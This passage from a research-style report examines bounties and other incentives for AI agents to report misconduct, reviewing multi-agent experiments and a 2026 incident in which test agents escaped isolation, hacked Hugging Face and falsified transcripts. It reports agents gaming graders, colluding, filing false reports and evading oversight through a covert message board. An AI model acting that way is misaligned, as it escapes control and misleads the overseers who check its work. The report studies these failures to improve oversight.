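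### Paying for the check itself

A system can also pay people for checking even if they find nothing, as long as it can tell who has checked. Mamageishvili and Felten propose requiring each checker of a rollup to post a short message occasionally. Whether a message is due depends on the checker's secret key and the correct result, so a checker must work out the result to know when to post. The system pays checkers who post when a message is due and takes the stake of those who don't.

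If a check costs $2 and a checker has to post a message one time in 100, the payment for that message must be at least $200 after the cost of posting, plus enough to compensate the checker for locking up its stake. Every checker then has a reason to check every result, and false results no longer get through. But the rollup pays the full cost of constant checking, however honest its users are.

*Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) relies on penalties instead. The rollup picks a checker at random, who must supply two numbers that combine to form the posted result. Only someone who has done the computation should know them. In Lee's model, penalties under $1,000 and tests on fewer than 1 percent of results can be enough to keep every checker attentive and the people posting results honest. The model assumes that all checkers face the same costs. A lazy checker might also still get the answer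 from a diligent one.

Arbitrum has chosen a more modest payment. Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing honest party service fees in Arbitrum BoLD* describes a fee for people who post honest results. The fee is about 3 to 4 percent a year, which is what they could have earned by staking the same money on Ethereum. It compensates them for tying up 3,600 ETH but not for computing costs, and the foundation insists that it is not a reward. At 3 percent, it would cost the project at most 108 ETH a year.

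Arbitrum can manage without larger payments partly because some people would check anyway. According to Landis, frequent users of a rollup may check it to protect their own money. Free software also lowers the cost of checking. Optimism's *op-challenger* monitors for invalid claims and challenges them automatically. Landis wrote in 2023 that the dilemma had not yet become a practical problem because rollups still limited who could post results. The case for planting errors and paying people for their attention therefore rests mostly on models, and rollups have so far relied more on free software and users with their own money at risk.

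An AI marketplace could similarly give a suppliers' association software that checks its members' negotiations.

### What a program cannot judge

All these systems depend on proof that a program can check. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) defines a property that Ethereum's slashing rules support: if the ledger ever splits, cryptographic proof identifies at least a certain number of the violators, with only a negligible chance of identifying an honest validator as a violator. The adjudicator in the earlier examples, by contrast, upheld 80 percent of true reports and 10 percent of false ones.

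Rollups achieve similar certainty for long computations with a *fraud proof*. Base's *Fault proof* describes how the two sides narrow their dispute to a single instruction that Ethereum can check directly. If they disagree about a computation with a billion steps, they can compare their results at the halfway point, keep the half where they first differ, and repeat. After about 30 rounds, only one step remains. This works because the same program with the same inputs must give the same result.

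The kitchen company's false quote has no such correct answer. The agent's signed message alone cannot prove that the rival made no offer, and even with the rival's records, someone may have to judge whether an informal remark counted as one. If the agent wrote only that it "expected" a better price elsewhere, people could reasonably disagree about whether it lied. Disputes over whether the agent broke its instructions raise the same problems, because the instructions are in the operator's private files and may be vague.

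A marketplace can set rules that let a program prove some kinds of misconduct. It could require sellers' agents to sign every offer, and forbid buyers' agents from citing a rival's price without attaching the signed offer. The invented quote would then break a rule that the supplier's software could check, and the supplier could claim the bounty without seeing the company's log. Spending limits, or a ban on promising the same goods to two buyers, could work the same way.

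But such rules cover only the claims the marketplace specified, and an agent under pressure to save money may switch to claims they don't cover. It could understate its budget, or falsely say that the company was about to stop using that kind of motor. Those lies could cost the supplier just as much, and proving them would still require someone with access to the operator's records and an adjudicator able to weigh that evidence.

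## Experiments on AI agents reporting other agents

An AI agent that reads the purchasing agent's messages and files might notice that the purchasing agent lied about its budget, even if no fixed rule could catch the lie. Whether a bounty would make the first agent report the lie depends on what the bounty changes. A developer can score reports highly during training, which adjusts the model so that it reports more often. A marketplace can add to a score or budget that the agent is trying to increase during a task. It can also pay the agent's owner, but this affects the agent only if the owner then changes the agent's instructions or software.

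*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) and *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) studied rewards during training. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026), language models competed for a score during a task. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated deposits and payments. None of these experiments tested whether real money leads owners to instruct their agents differently.

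### Teams that stopped reporting to outsiders

Zarov and colleagues trained a language model with 120 billion parameters to work in teams. One copy acted as chief executive and could hire up to eight others as specialists, who shared files and a message board. Their tasks ranged from writing software to betting on sports. Every agent received the same credit for the team's result, and the training did not reward reporting to outsiders.

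The researchers ran three scenarios 30 times each at ten points in training. In the first, agents could take control from a human committee or raise a concern with an independent inspector-general. In the second, engineers had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report about a product that might catch fire, and they could tell a regulator. In the third, modelled on a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack, and they could alert the team running the evaluation.

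| Scenario | Agents that took part in the harm | Reports at step 50 of training | Lowest level afterwards | Reports at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | None | 100% of runs | 7% of runs or fewer | 7% of runs or fewer |
| Doctored safety report | 1% or fewer | 68% of engineers | 36–38% of engineers | 53% of engineers |
| Cyberattack | None | 77% of runs | 0% of runs | 0% of runs |

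The agents almost always refused to do harm, but in two of the scenarios they almost stopped telling anyone outside the team, though they usually considered it. In the cyberattack scenario, some agent considered alerting the evaluation team in at least 97 percent of runs up to step 180, and in 70 percent at step 200. From step 150 onwards, agents sent a report in no more than 3 percent of runs.

A marketplace needs agents to report misconduct as well as refuse to take part in it. If the kitchen company's order-checking agent refuses to approve an invented quote but tells nobody outside the company, the company can give the job to an agent that will approve it, and the motor supplier never learns of the lie.

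Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because the training never rewarded it, but they did not isolate the cause. They did not compare the model with a copy trained to work alone using the same amount of computing, so ordinary training on tasks might have had the same effect. The second scenario also complicates their explanation, because reports to the regulator returned to 68 percent by step 190, before easing again, although the training still did not reward them. A behaviour that training neither rewards nor punishes may drift, in which case a developer could not count on its rate staying high or low.

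The agents did not become less helpful in general. The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10 percent to nearly 60 percent. The agents also responded to consequences within a task. In a game about contributing to a common fund, players who could punish each other contributed 94 to 97 percent of their money throughout training. Without punishment, contributions fell from 81 percent at step 100 to 31 percent at step 150 and recovered only to about half. A reward offered during a task could therefore plausibly restore reporting, but the game had no informants. The researchers plan to try rewarding outside reports.

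### When fines for silence fail to teach reporting

Casheekar and Tangirala give a mathematical reason why a team that has learned to keep quiet may stay quiet, even after an auditor makes silence a losing strategy. In their game, several agents witness the same unsafe task, and any of them can stop it by reporting it. The team earns a reward if the task goes ahead. An auditor checks agents at random and fines those that kept silent.

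Suppose four agents witness the same task, which earns their team 1 point if it goes ahead. If all four stay silent, the team expects to lose 1.5 points in fines and ends up with −0.5. If all four report, the team earns nothing and loses nothing, so it is better off when everyone reports.

Now suppose the four are copies of one model, so that each stays silent with the same probability p but makes its own random choice. With k witnesses, a task worth B and total expected fines of D when all are silent, the team's expected reward is

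Bp^k − Dp.

The task goes ahead only if all the witnesses stay silent, which has probability p^k. Each agent risks a fine for its own silence whatever the others do. With B = 1, k = 4 and D = 1.5, the rewards are as follows.

| Chance that each agent stays silent | Chance that the task goes ahead | Expected fines | Team's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| 90% | 66% | 1.35 | −0.69 |
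| 72% | 27% | 1.08 | −0.81 |
| 50% | 6% | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| 25% | 0.4% | 0.38 | −0.37 |
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

This kind of training changes the model in small steps towards a higher reward. If a silent team begins to report 10 percent of the time, its reward falls from −0.50 to −0.69, so the training pushes it back to silence. Further reporting raises the reward only once the chance of silence is below about 72 percent.

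Training gets stuck because the first agent to report loses the team the whole point for the task but avoids only its own quarter of the fines, 0.375. The other three could then avoid 0.375 each with no further loss, but the training never gets that far. In general, the reward changes at a rate of kBp^(k−1) − D as silence increases, and this rate is kB − D when every agent is silent. Training therefore stays stuck at silence until D exceeds kB, or 4 points in this example, although reporting is the better policy once D exceeds B, or 1 point.

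Extra witnesses make this trap harder to escape because they are copies that learn together. In bribery theory, extra witnesses make silence more expensive to buy, but the theory assumes that each witness decides independently. Four copies of one monitoring agent may therefore be less useful to a marketplace than four agents from different developers.

Separately trained models can escape the trap with the same 1.5 points of fines. Suppose the auditor puts 1.2 points on one agent and 0.1 on each of the other three. The first agent can gain at most 1 point for the team by staying silent, so it learns to report whatever the others do. The task then never goes ahead, so the others gain nothing by staying silent, and a fine of 0.1 is enough to teach them to report. Splitting the fines evenly would fail because each agent's fine would be 0.375, less than the 1 point its silence can gain for the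 team. In one balanced family of games, Casheekar and Tangirala proved that sufficient audits cost exactly k times as much for a single shared model as for a separate model in each role.

They tested the idea on 24 patterns of witnesses, each with 64 agents and 128 tasks. The agents were small neural networks that had already learned to stay silent and reported only about once in 100,000 decisions. When agents that witnessed the same task never shared a network, 51.20 percent of unsafe tasks went ahead. When the researchers shuffled the agents into groups of the same sizes, 84.79 percent went ahead. Separation reduced unsafe completions by 33.59 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 21.03 to 45.13.

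Teams recovered fully in only 9 of 48 runs with separated witnesses. The researchers counted a recovery as full if the team let through fewer than 1 percent of unsafe tasks and completed at least 90 percent of legitimate ones. Eight of the nine teams had the same ring-shaped pattern of witnesses. One likely obstacle is that silent agents give the training very little to learn from. A typical batch of experience had an 82 percent chance of containing no report of an unsafe task.

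Some of the benefit of separation also came from the researchers designing the audits for the separated groups. When the shuffled groups got their own audits, the advantage shrank to 26.03 points. With twice the budget for both, it was 4.78 points, too small to distinguish from zero. An auditor with a larger budget may not need separate models.

The share of unsafe tasks that went ahead also depended on how the auditor allocated its budget. On 24 further patterns, it was 57.41 percent when audits were chosen so that one group after another would learn to report, and 99.98 percent when the same budget was spread evenly. Choosing audits this way requires the auditor to know who can witness which tasks. When the researchers designed the audits and groups with the wrong witnesses for 10 percent of tasks, unsafe completions under separation rose from 51.20 to 66.45 percent.

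A fully shared network recovered in all 48 runs when a single random draw decided whether all agents reported or all stayed silent, and in none when each agent made its own draw. However, the single draw also changed how the training explored alternatives. Outside the game, a team that can only report everything or nothing would also stop legitimate work whenever it occurred alongside unsafe tasks.

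These results concern fines for silence in small networks, so they do not show how language models respond to bounties. The auditor also knew in advance which situations were unsafe. The agents met the same eight situations repeatedly, so they never had to recognise an unfamiliar kind of misconduct.

Casheekar and Tangirala did not test a bounty, but the formula can help design one. Paying every witness 0.375 for reporting would leave the team in the same trap as fining every silent witness 0.375, because the reward would vary with p in the same way. If the marketplace instead paid the team one bounty, R, for each unsafe task that any member stopped, the expected reward would be Bp^k + R(1 − p^k). This rises steadily as silence falls whenever R is greater than B. With R at 1.5 and no fines, the team would earn 1 point with complete silence, 1.17 with 10 percent reporting and 1.5 with full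 reporting.

Under that bounty, the team would earn 1.5 points for starting an unsafe task and then stopping it, but nothing for leaving it alone. This encourages the staged violations that Garoupa and Klerman warned about. A fine charged only when an unsafe task goes ahead would avoid this problem. Casheekar and Tangirala found that such a fine also removes the trap in an example with two witnesses.

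### Rivals that report each other

Ye and Steinhardt studied language models that could lie about each other, unlike the agents in the reporting game, which could only stay silent or report truthfully. In one simulation, agents advertised products on social media and competed for votes from simulated users. In another, they ran rival chatbots, and in a third they fished the same lake. Each simulation had rules, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and any agent could report another for breaking them.

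Half of the agents were bad actors. The researchers made some by training a model on bad medical advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the simulations. They made others by instructing the model to win at all costs. In some versions, they also hinted that it should abuse the reporting system or openly ordered it to.

Informants were not paid, but a successful report removed a rival, who then scored nothing for the rest of the game. Under the simplest rule, any report removed its target. In the advertising and chatbot simulations, the agents trained on bad advice and insecure code filed a much higher share of false reports than the good agents did, although nobody had taught them to. The rule removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

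In the fishing simulation, the same kind of agent reported mostly accurately. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the informant's incentives. An advertiser benefits when any competitor is removed, honest or not, but a fisher benefits most from removing those who overfish. The motor supplier is like the fisher, because it loses money when the purchasing agent lies. Another equipment maker that buys the same motors is like the advertiser, and might want the kitchen company excluded for any reason. A marketplace could ask for stronger evidence when the informant competes with the accused. Ye and Steinhardt similarly suggest considering rivalry when weighing a report.

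However, an owner's instructions can override an agent's interest in accuracy. When the researchers told agents to win aggressively, false reports became common even in the fishing simulation and removed most of the fishers within three rounds.

The researchers then compared five rules for handling reports. The table gives the results for bad actors trained on unrelated data. A score of 1 means a rule did no better than removing agents at random, and a higher score means it removed more rule-breakers for each good agent lost.

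| Rule | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove the informant if the report fails | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Give more weight to informants with good records | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| The same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing an informant after one failed report works like requiring a report deposit so large that no informant who loses it can pay another. This rule scored worse than chance among the chatbots, because both the good agents and the small model that checked their reports sometimes made mistakes. But when the researchers openly told the bad chatbots to abuse the system, the rule scored 6.83, far above the 1.83 for growing penalties. A harsh penalty works well against blatant liars, but not when honest informants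 are sometimes wrong.

The rules based on records give each informant a reputation of

(2 + accurate reports) ÷ (3 + accurate reports + false reports).

A new agent starts with a reputation of two thirds, which is just enough for one report to trigger a check. An agent with six accurate reports and three false ones has a reputation of 8/12, also two thirds, so it can lie in a third of its reports and still trigger checks. Growing penalties close this loophole by counting the first false report as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9. The same agent's reputation is then 8/27, or about 30 percent, and a single report from it no longer triggers a check. Out of 300 reports, an agent could file 100 false ones under the simpler formula and keep a high enough reputation to trigger checks, but only nine under growing penalties.

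Growing penalties ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and bad actor, so they are a sensible default for a marketplace that doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect. But the researchers used a language model to judge which agents had broken the rules. Its verdicts matched those of a more expensive judge in 81 to 89 percent of cases, and it tended to miss violations, so some of the reports it counted as false may have been true.

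Better handling of reports does not address violations that nobody reports. Ye and Steinhardt describe reports in their simulations as "voluntary and sparse" and suggest two remedies that they did not test. A platform could require each agent to review a randomly chosen agent every few rounds, or pay small bonuses for verified reports. Compulsory review resembles the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat and would not depend on a bounty. Bonuses would reward accuracy, but an agent that gains from removing a rival might report without one, while an agent with no rival to remove might need a larger payment.

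### Proposed bounties and one partial test

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes a bounty pool for agents that report each other. If an agent sees a pattern that would be very unlikely under honest competition, such as bidders taking turns to win, it can flag the pattern to an automated or human overseer. The pool pays the agent if the overseer confirms the flag. The paper also proposes "shadow agents", which watch messages and prices without competing and earn rewards only for detecting collusion. It lists possibilities and problems but does not simulate the pool, so it provides no evidence that bounties work.

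An agent may take part in collusion without recognising it. For example, two pricing programs can both learn to charge high prices without exchanging a message that either could disclose. Neither program would have anything to report for a bounty, but the bounty could still reward a shadow agent that compares their prices from outside.

Another difficulty is that an agent with a bad record can return as a slightly altered copy, which would start again at two thirds under Ye and Steinhardt's formula. A marketplace could prevent this by attaching the record and the deposit to the owner instead of the agent, if it can identify the owner.

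Idowu and colleagues also warn that colluding agents might take turns reporting each other for the money, or punish an informant later. To deter retaliation, they describe a rule by Banerjee that guarantees the income of the first seller to abandon a price-fixing scheme, but pays out only if the others cut their prices to punish that seller. If this makes punishment pointless, the guarantee should rarely have to be paid. A marketplace could make a similar promise to the motor supplier, which risks losing $60,000 a year in orders from the kitchen company. But the marketplace would have to distinguish retaliation from an ordinary change of supplier, which is harder than observing a price cut.

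Liu and colleagues developed a more detailed scheme and tested parts of it. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins. An agent that reports a plan to collude receives the deposits of all the other agents in the plan, but it must put up a second deposit to make the report. Encryption hides who reported, and a program on a blockchain makes the payments.

In the main simulation, ten agents chose tasks worth 100 each from a common pool, with deposits of 1,000 at risk. Between two and five of them colluded, either by giving way to each other to monopolise tasks or by blocking other agents' paths. The scheme restored task completion to about its normal level and left the true informant with the highest income. An agent that filed a false report ended with about 6,000, compared with about 7,000 for honest behaviour.

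But the researchers decided in advance which agents would report, and in every condition they had the system accept the one true report and reject the false ones. The results therefore show who would gain and lose under the scheme, but not whether agents would choose to report or whether anyone could judge their reports so accurately.

A separate test by Liu and colleagues comes closer to measuring the effect of a bounty. They removed one part of the scheme at a time and recorded how many language-model agents colluded. With a deposit of 500, removing the reward for reporting raised the collusion rate of agents running on OpenAI's GPT model from 53 to 67 percent. The bounty appears to have deterred some collusion, perhaps because each agent expected its partners to report. With a deposit of 1,000, removing anonymity raised the rate among agents running on the DeepSeek model from 63 to 85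 percent. Without any deposits, every agent colluded.

This result is evidence that a bounty can influence language-model agents, at least in a simulation. The 14-point difference comes from one model at one deposit size. It measures collusion, not how many witnesses would report misconduct by others or how many of their reports would be true. A marketplace also can't convert it into a dollar amount, because the agents' owners had no money at stake.

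The scheme is also less suited to misconduct that is discovered late, because it pays nothing for reports made after the harm has occurred. This rule stops agents from profiting from collusion and then collecting a bounty too, but it also means that an agent that found last month's invented quote in the log would earn nothing. A marketplace could apply the rule only to participants in the misconduct, so that uninvolved witnesses could still earn a bounty.

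The system checks a report by waiting to see whether the accused agents do what the informant predicted. If they abandon the plan, the report looks false, and the informant may lose its deposit because it prevented the harm. Liu and colleagues expect colluders to have posted money with each other as a guarantee, which would discourage them from backing out and compensate the informant if they did. A group without such a guarantee could cancel without forfeiting any money. Accepting messages about the plan as proof would protect informants better, but the marketplace would have to rule out forgeries.

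Giving the informant all the other deposits would let one owner with several agents stage violations at no cost. The scheme avoids this risk by assuming that every agent is independent. The reward also grows with the number of agents accused, which makes false accusations more tempting. With deposits of 1,000, an agent that accuses four innocent others could gain 4,000 or lose 1,000, so lying is profitable on average if the system accepts more than one in five such reports.

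### Whether agents should be informants

Even if a bounty worked, people might not want their AI agents to report on them. In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) support whistleblowing by machines in principle, but point out that an AI agent has at least two masters. The company that produced it can monitor and change how it works, while the user gives it tasks and trusts it with information. An agent that reports misconduct may break a duty of secrecy to either of them, whereas an employee who reports an employer breaks one such duty.

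Privacy is the most serious objection when the report concerns an ordinary user. Slavkovik and colleagues discuss a smart speaker that records people planning a terrorist attack and a smart house that calls the police because it detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. They favour very strong privacy at home and ask regulators to decide the exceptions. Their own design covers only reports about the organisation that makes or deploys the agent, and they treat disclosures about users as a separate question of confidentiality.

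The purchasing agent's log may contain trade secrets and employees' personal messages. To protect these, an agent reporting a false quote could send the marketplace only the quote and the messages needed to understand it. An attacker might still trick the agent into sending confidential files as evidence. Limiting who can receive reports and what kinds of file the agent can attach would reduce that risk.

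Users may also stop trusting an agent that can report them. The kitchen company's staff might hide awkward facts from it, which would make it less useful as an assistant and less able to detect misconduct. The company might also choose a different agent, much as some employers avoid hiring people who seem likely to blow the whistle. Slavkovik and colleagues expect producers to resist building the feature because it costs money and would weaken their advantage of knowing more than their users. A marketplace could require a reporting channel in every agent that trades there, so that no operator could gain an advantage by choosing an agent less likely to report. But it could not easily stop the company from keeping sensitive work on a separate system.

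An agent may also report something innocent. The purchasing agent could have heard a rival's price by telephone, leaving no written quote for the order-checking agent to find. Slavkovik and colleagues would screen each report by checking whether the reporting agent had proper access to the information, made a specific allegation, and gave a coherent account that reliable evidence did not contradict. These conditions are reasonable for opening an investigation but too weak for taking a company's stake, because there may be no evidence against a well-written false report.

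An agent that emails a journalist on its own initiative makes a decision that neither its producer nor its user authorised it to make. Slavkovik and colleagues would restrict reports to approved channels, used in a set order. The agent would normally report first to the company's internal compliance staff. It could go to an independent auditor or a regulator if the case is urgent or the internal report fails. If the kitchen company accepts these rules when it joins the marketplace, the agent is reporting with its operator's consent.

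An agent that reports internally first also warns a dishonest company, as a human employee would, and the company could then delete the evidence or switch off the agent. The marketplace could receive a sealed, time-stamped copy of each internal report and open it if the company didn't respond within a few days. The copy would also make it harder for the company to claim later that it knew nothing. Somebody has to read the reports, though. Casheekar and Tangirala mention a group of 100 research agents in which some complained about fraudulent proofs through a channel that nobody monitored.

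Slavkovik and colleagues would protect the informant by replacing its identity with a pseudonym and keeping the real name in a vault that only designated investigators could open. This helps conceal the informant when many agents have seen the same messages. If only the order-checking agent reads the purchasing log, the marketplace would also need random investigations to hide who reported.

Slavkovik and colleagues write that reports about other agents may be the hardest to justify, because it is unclear how much one agent can know about another's behaviour. The supplier's agent, for example, holds only half the proof that a quote was invented. A marketplace could therefore let agents report a suspicion without alleging a violation, and pay only if its own comparison of the records confirms the suspicion.

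The law on reporting by AI agents is unsettled. A European Union directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, but Slavkovik and colleagues ask whether it also protects an engineer who sets up an AI system to make such reports automatically. They also ask who is liable when a machine makes a mistaken report. Without answers, the engineer may risk her job by installing the reporting channel, and the agent's owner may risk a lawsuit by allowing its use.

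## AI incidents and the position of people who could report them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff and security tools had detected misbehavior by the agents several times in the previous six weeks, but the company learned of the attack only after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI and outside investigators have since published detailed accounts, which help show where a bounty might have mattered and where something else was missing.

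### The warnings before the attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests how well a model can break into software. OpenAI had tried to cut them off from the internet and from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents still turned a shared tool for installing software into a message board, first during training in May and again during the test in July. The timeline below combines that account with OpenAI's technical report, released the same day, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

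| Date | What came to light | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the later response did not learn how significant this was |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
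| July 4–5 | The shared tool crashed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the tool and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected them | OpenAI did not yet know |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began to investigate and to stop the tests |
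| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence | OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents and disclosed this on July 21 |

Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone at OpenAI avoided looking for fear of a penalty. People saw parts of the problem but did not understand what it meant. A bounty might have given someone on the May team a reason to tell an outsider. It would have added little on June 27, because the information had already reached people who could have stopped the test.

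OpenAI also had AI systems suited to catching this kind of misconduct. These chain-of-thought monitors read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI ran them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. The tests also lacked the second AI model that checks risky actions for OpenAI's customers. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors after it knew what to look for.

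cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis from a European policy institute, argues that such monitors offer little practical protection, because spotting misconduct in one transcript is much easier than raising useful alarms across millions. The June alert points to a further difficulty. The alarm worked, staff found the message board, and the test still went on.

OpenAI finally discovered the attack through an alert about an intrusion into its own network, the kind of harm that any company wants to know about. Hugging Face itself used AI tools to find the intrusion into its systems and then reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial models refused to process the attack data, so the company did the analysis with a model it could run on its own computers.

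When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not know which AI model was behind it. OpenAI then found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had left on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's records also contained the name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face could prove the harm but needed help to identify the operator, much as the motor supplier needs its rival's records to prove that a quote was false. A marketplace could require every agent to sign its messages with a key that identifies its operator. This would help trace lies told in ordinary trading, but an agent that has escaped its operator's controls might not sign anything.

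### Agents that refused but did not report

The agents knew the most about the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents did with that knowledge. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

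The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered telling a human about the hacking or cheating. They found between three and six, and none of them sent an alert. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others saw no easy way to reach a person and did not look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

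Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few acted on their doubts. One decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. Zarov and colleagues later found the same pattern in training, with agents refusing but not reporting.

The search may have missed some cases. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read most of the transcripts. About 5 percent of the agents in the incident ran on that model, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. But even if the true number of cases were ten times as high, fewer than one agent in 20 would have considered raising an alert.

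Nobody has tested whether a bounty for reporting other agents would have produced an informant in this setting. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and many had no honest way to get one. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A bonus for reporting the cheating would have given these agents another way to score. OpenAI is now expanding a related reward for honesty about an agent's own work, given to models that recognise a broken task and then stop safely or ask for clarification.

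Some of the agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task so that the rest could learn something about the grading system. One agent that still had a large budget resisted at first, then gave in when others urged it to sacrifice its run. Agents that behave like this might turn down a bonus for reporting their peers. But many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

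The incident also illustrates a risk in threatening agents with detection. The agents wrongly believed that the grading system would read their transcripts to see how they had found each answer. Instead of giving up on cheating, they worked on ways to falsify the transcripts. The investigators found falsified output in at least 96 transcripts. Every case they found was a small and obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler falsification. This is another reason for a marketplace to keep its own copy of an agent's messages and actions where the agent cannot access it.

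### A complaint channel that nobody read

Agents in a Google DeepMind experiment complained about cheating without being asked or paid to. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), by six DeepMind researchers, describes the experiment, which appears to be the one with 100 research agents that Casheekar and Tangirala mention. The agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. A program checked each proof, and the agents' instructions forbade cheating.

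The agents solved 37 problems honestly in the first 57 minutes. Then one of them found a flaw that made the checking program accept worthless proofs. The system put every accepted proof in a shared library, so others could copy the trick, and within 27 minutes agents had "solved" the remaining 34 problems. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, 9 percent of the agents cheated without hesitation and 5 percent cheated after first refusing. Another 24 percent objected to the cheating or reported it, and 62 percent never noticed it.

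Of the 38 agents that noticed, 24 objected. They warned other agents, boycotted the work, proposed repairs and filed complaints through a feedback tool that they believed reached the organisers. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, adds that even some of the agents that had cheated sent technical reports of the flaw. But the researchers did not read the complaints until the run had ended.

Several differences may explain why these agents, unlike OpenAI's, spoke up. They had a channel for complaints, and their instructions stated that the organisers would reject any cheating. They also had something to gain. Only the first agent to submit an accepted proof got credit for a problem, so every cheat took a problem away from an honest agent, and several objectors asked the organisers to strip the cheats of credit. The agents in Ye and Steinhardt's fishing simulation likewise lost when others overfished,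 whereas at OpenAI one agent's cheating method could help all the others. The two groups also ran on different models, so the comparison does not show which of these differences mattered most.

The experiment still shows why a bounty needs someone to read the reports. Otherwise, an informant has no chance of an award, however large the bounty or the stake. Unread reports can also encourage misconduct. One DeepMind agent saw others cheat without consequence and concluded that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff".

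The recipient also has to act quickly. After the incident, OpenAI told staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. DeepMind's agents took only 27 minutes to finish off the problems. Software would have to make the first response to misconduct that fast. One of the objectors had built a working test of the flaw. Software could have run it at once, and the organisers could then have frozen new submissions until a person had looked into it.

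Clark reports that the agents could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise a cheat. Giving them such powers outright would be risky, since Ye and Steinhardt found that when removal is easy, dishonest agents use it to get rid of rivals. A temporary hold is safer. If a supplier's agent reports an invented quote, the marketplace could delay payment on that order while it compares the records, and leave the stake alone until an adjudicator rules.

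People with the authority to act also need rules on when to use it. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff could have recommended stopping the test but saw no need to. The company has since promised clearer rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, who must respond, and who can stop or restart a test. A marketplace should write such rules before it offers a bounty, or it may pay for warnings that staff are free to ignore.

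### What disclosure may cost

Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that nothing required OpenAI to publish this level of detail or to let outside researchers in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the week it published its findings, and that other states had asked the company to preserve documents.

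By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

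The EU's AI Act may not cover such incidents. cep argues that the Hugging Face attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting duties, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also notes that the rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack. If so, a company in the same position could have kept quiet without breaching these duties.

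These inquiries show a possible drawback of disclosure, but there is no sign yet that companies are disclosing less. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta both reported similar incidents in the weeks after the attack. Investigating serious breaches is also part of a regulator's job, and regulators may take a company's openness into account. These cases don't yet show whether regulators treat companies that disclose differently from companies that someone else exposes.

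OpenAI also had less to gain from silence than most operators would. Hugging Face had already told the police and published its own account, and its records pointed to an OpenAI server. This fits Arlen's argument that a company is more willing to report itself when it expects someone else to find the misconduct. If the agents had broken into a company with weak security, only OpenAI might have known about the attack, and it would have had more reason to stay silent.

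### Which employees the law protects

Suppose an engineer at an AI company in California notices a message board like the one OpenAI's team saw in May, and her managers let the test continue. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was written for people in her position. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company who can look into the problem. It also bars contracts that prevent such reports and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

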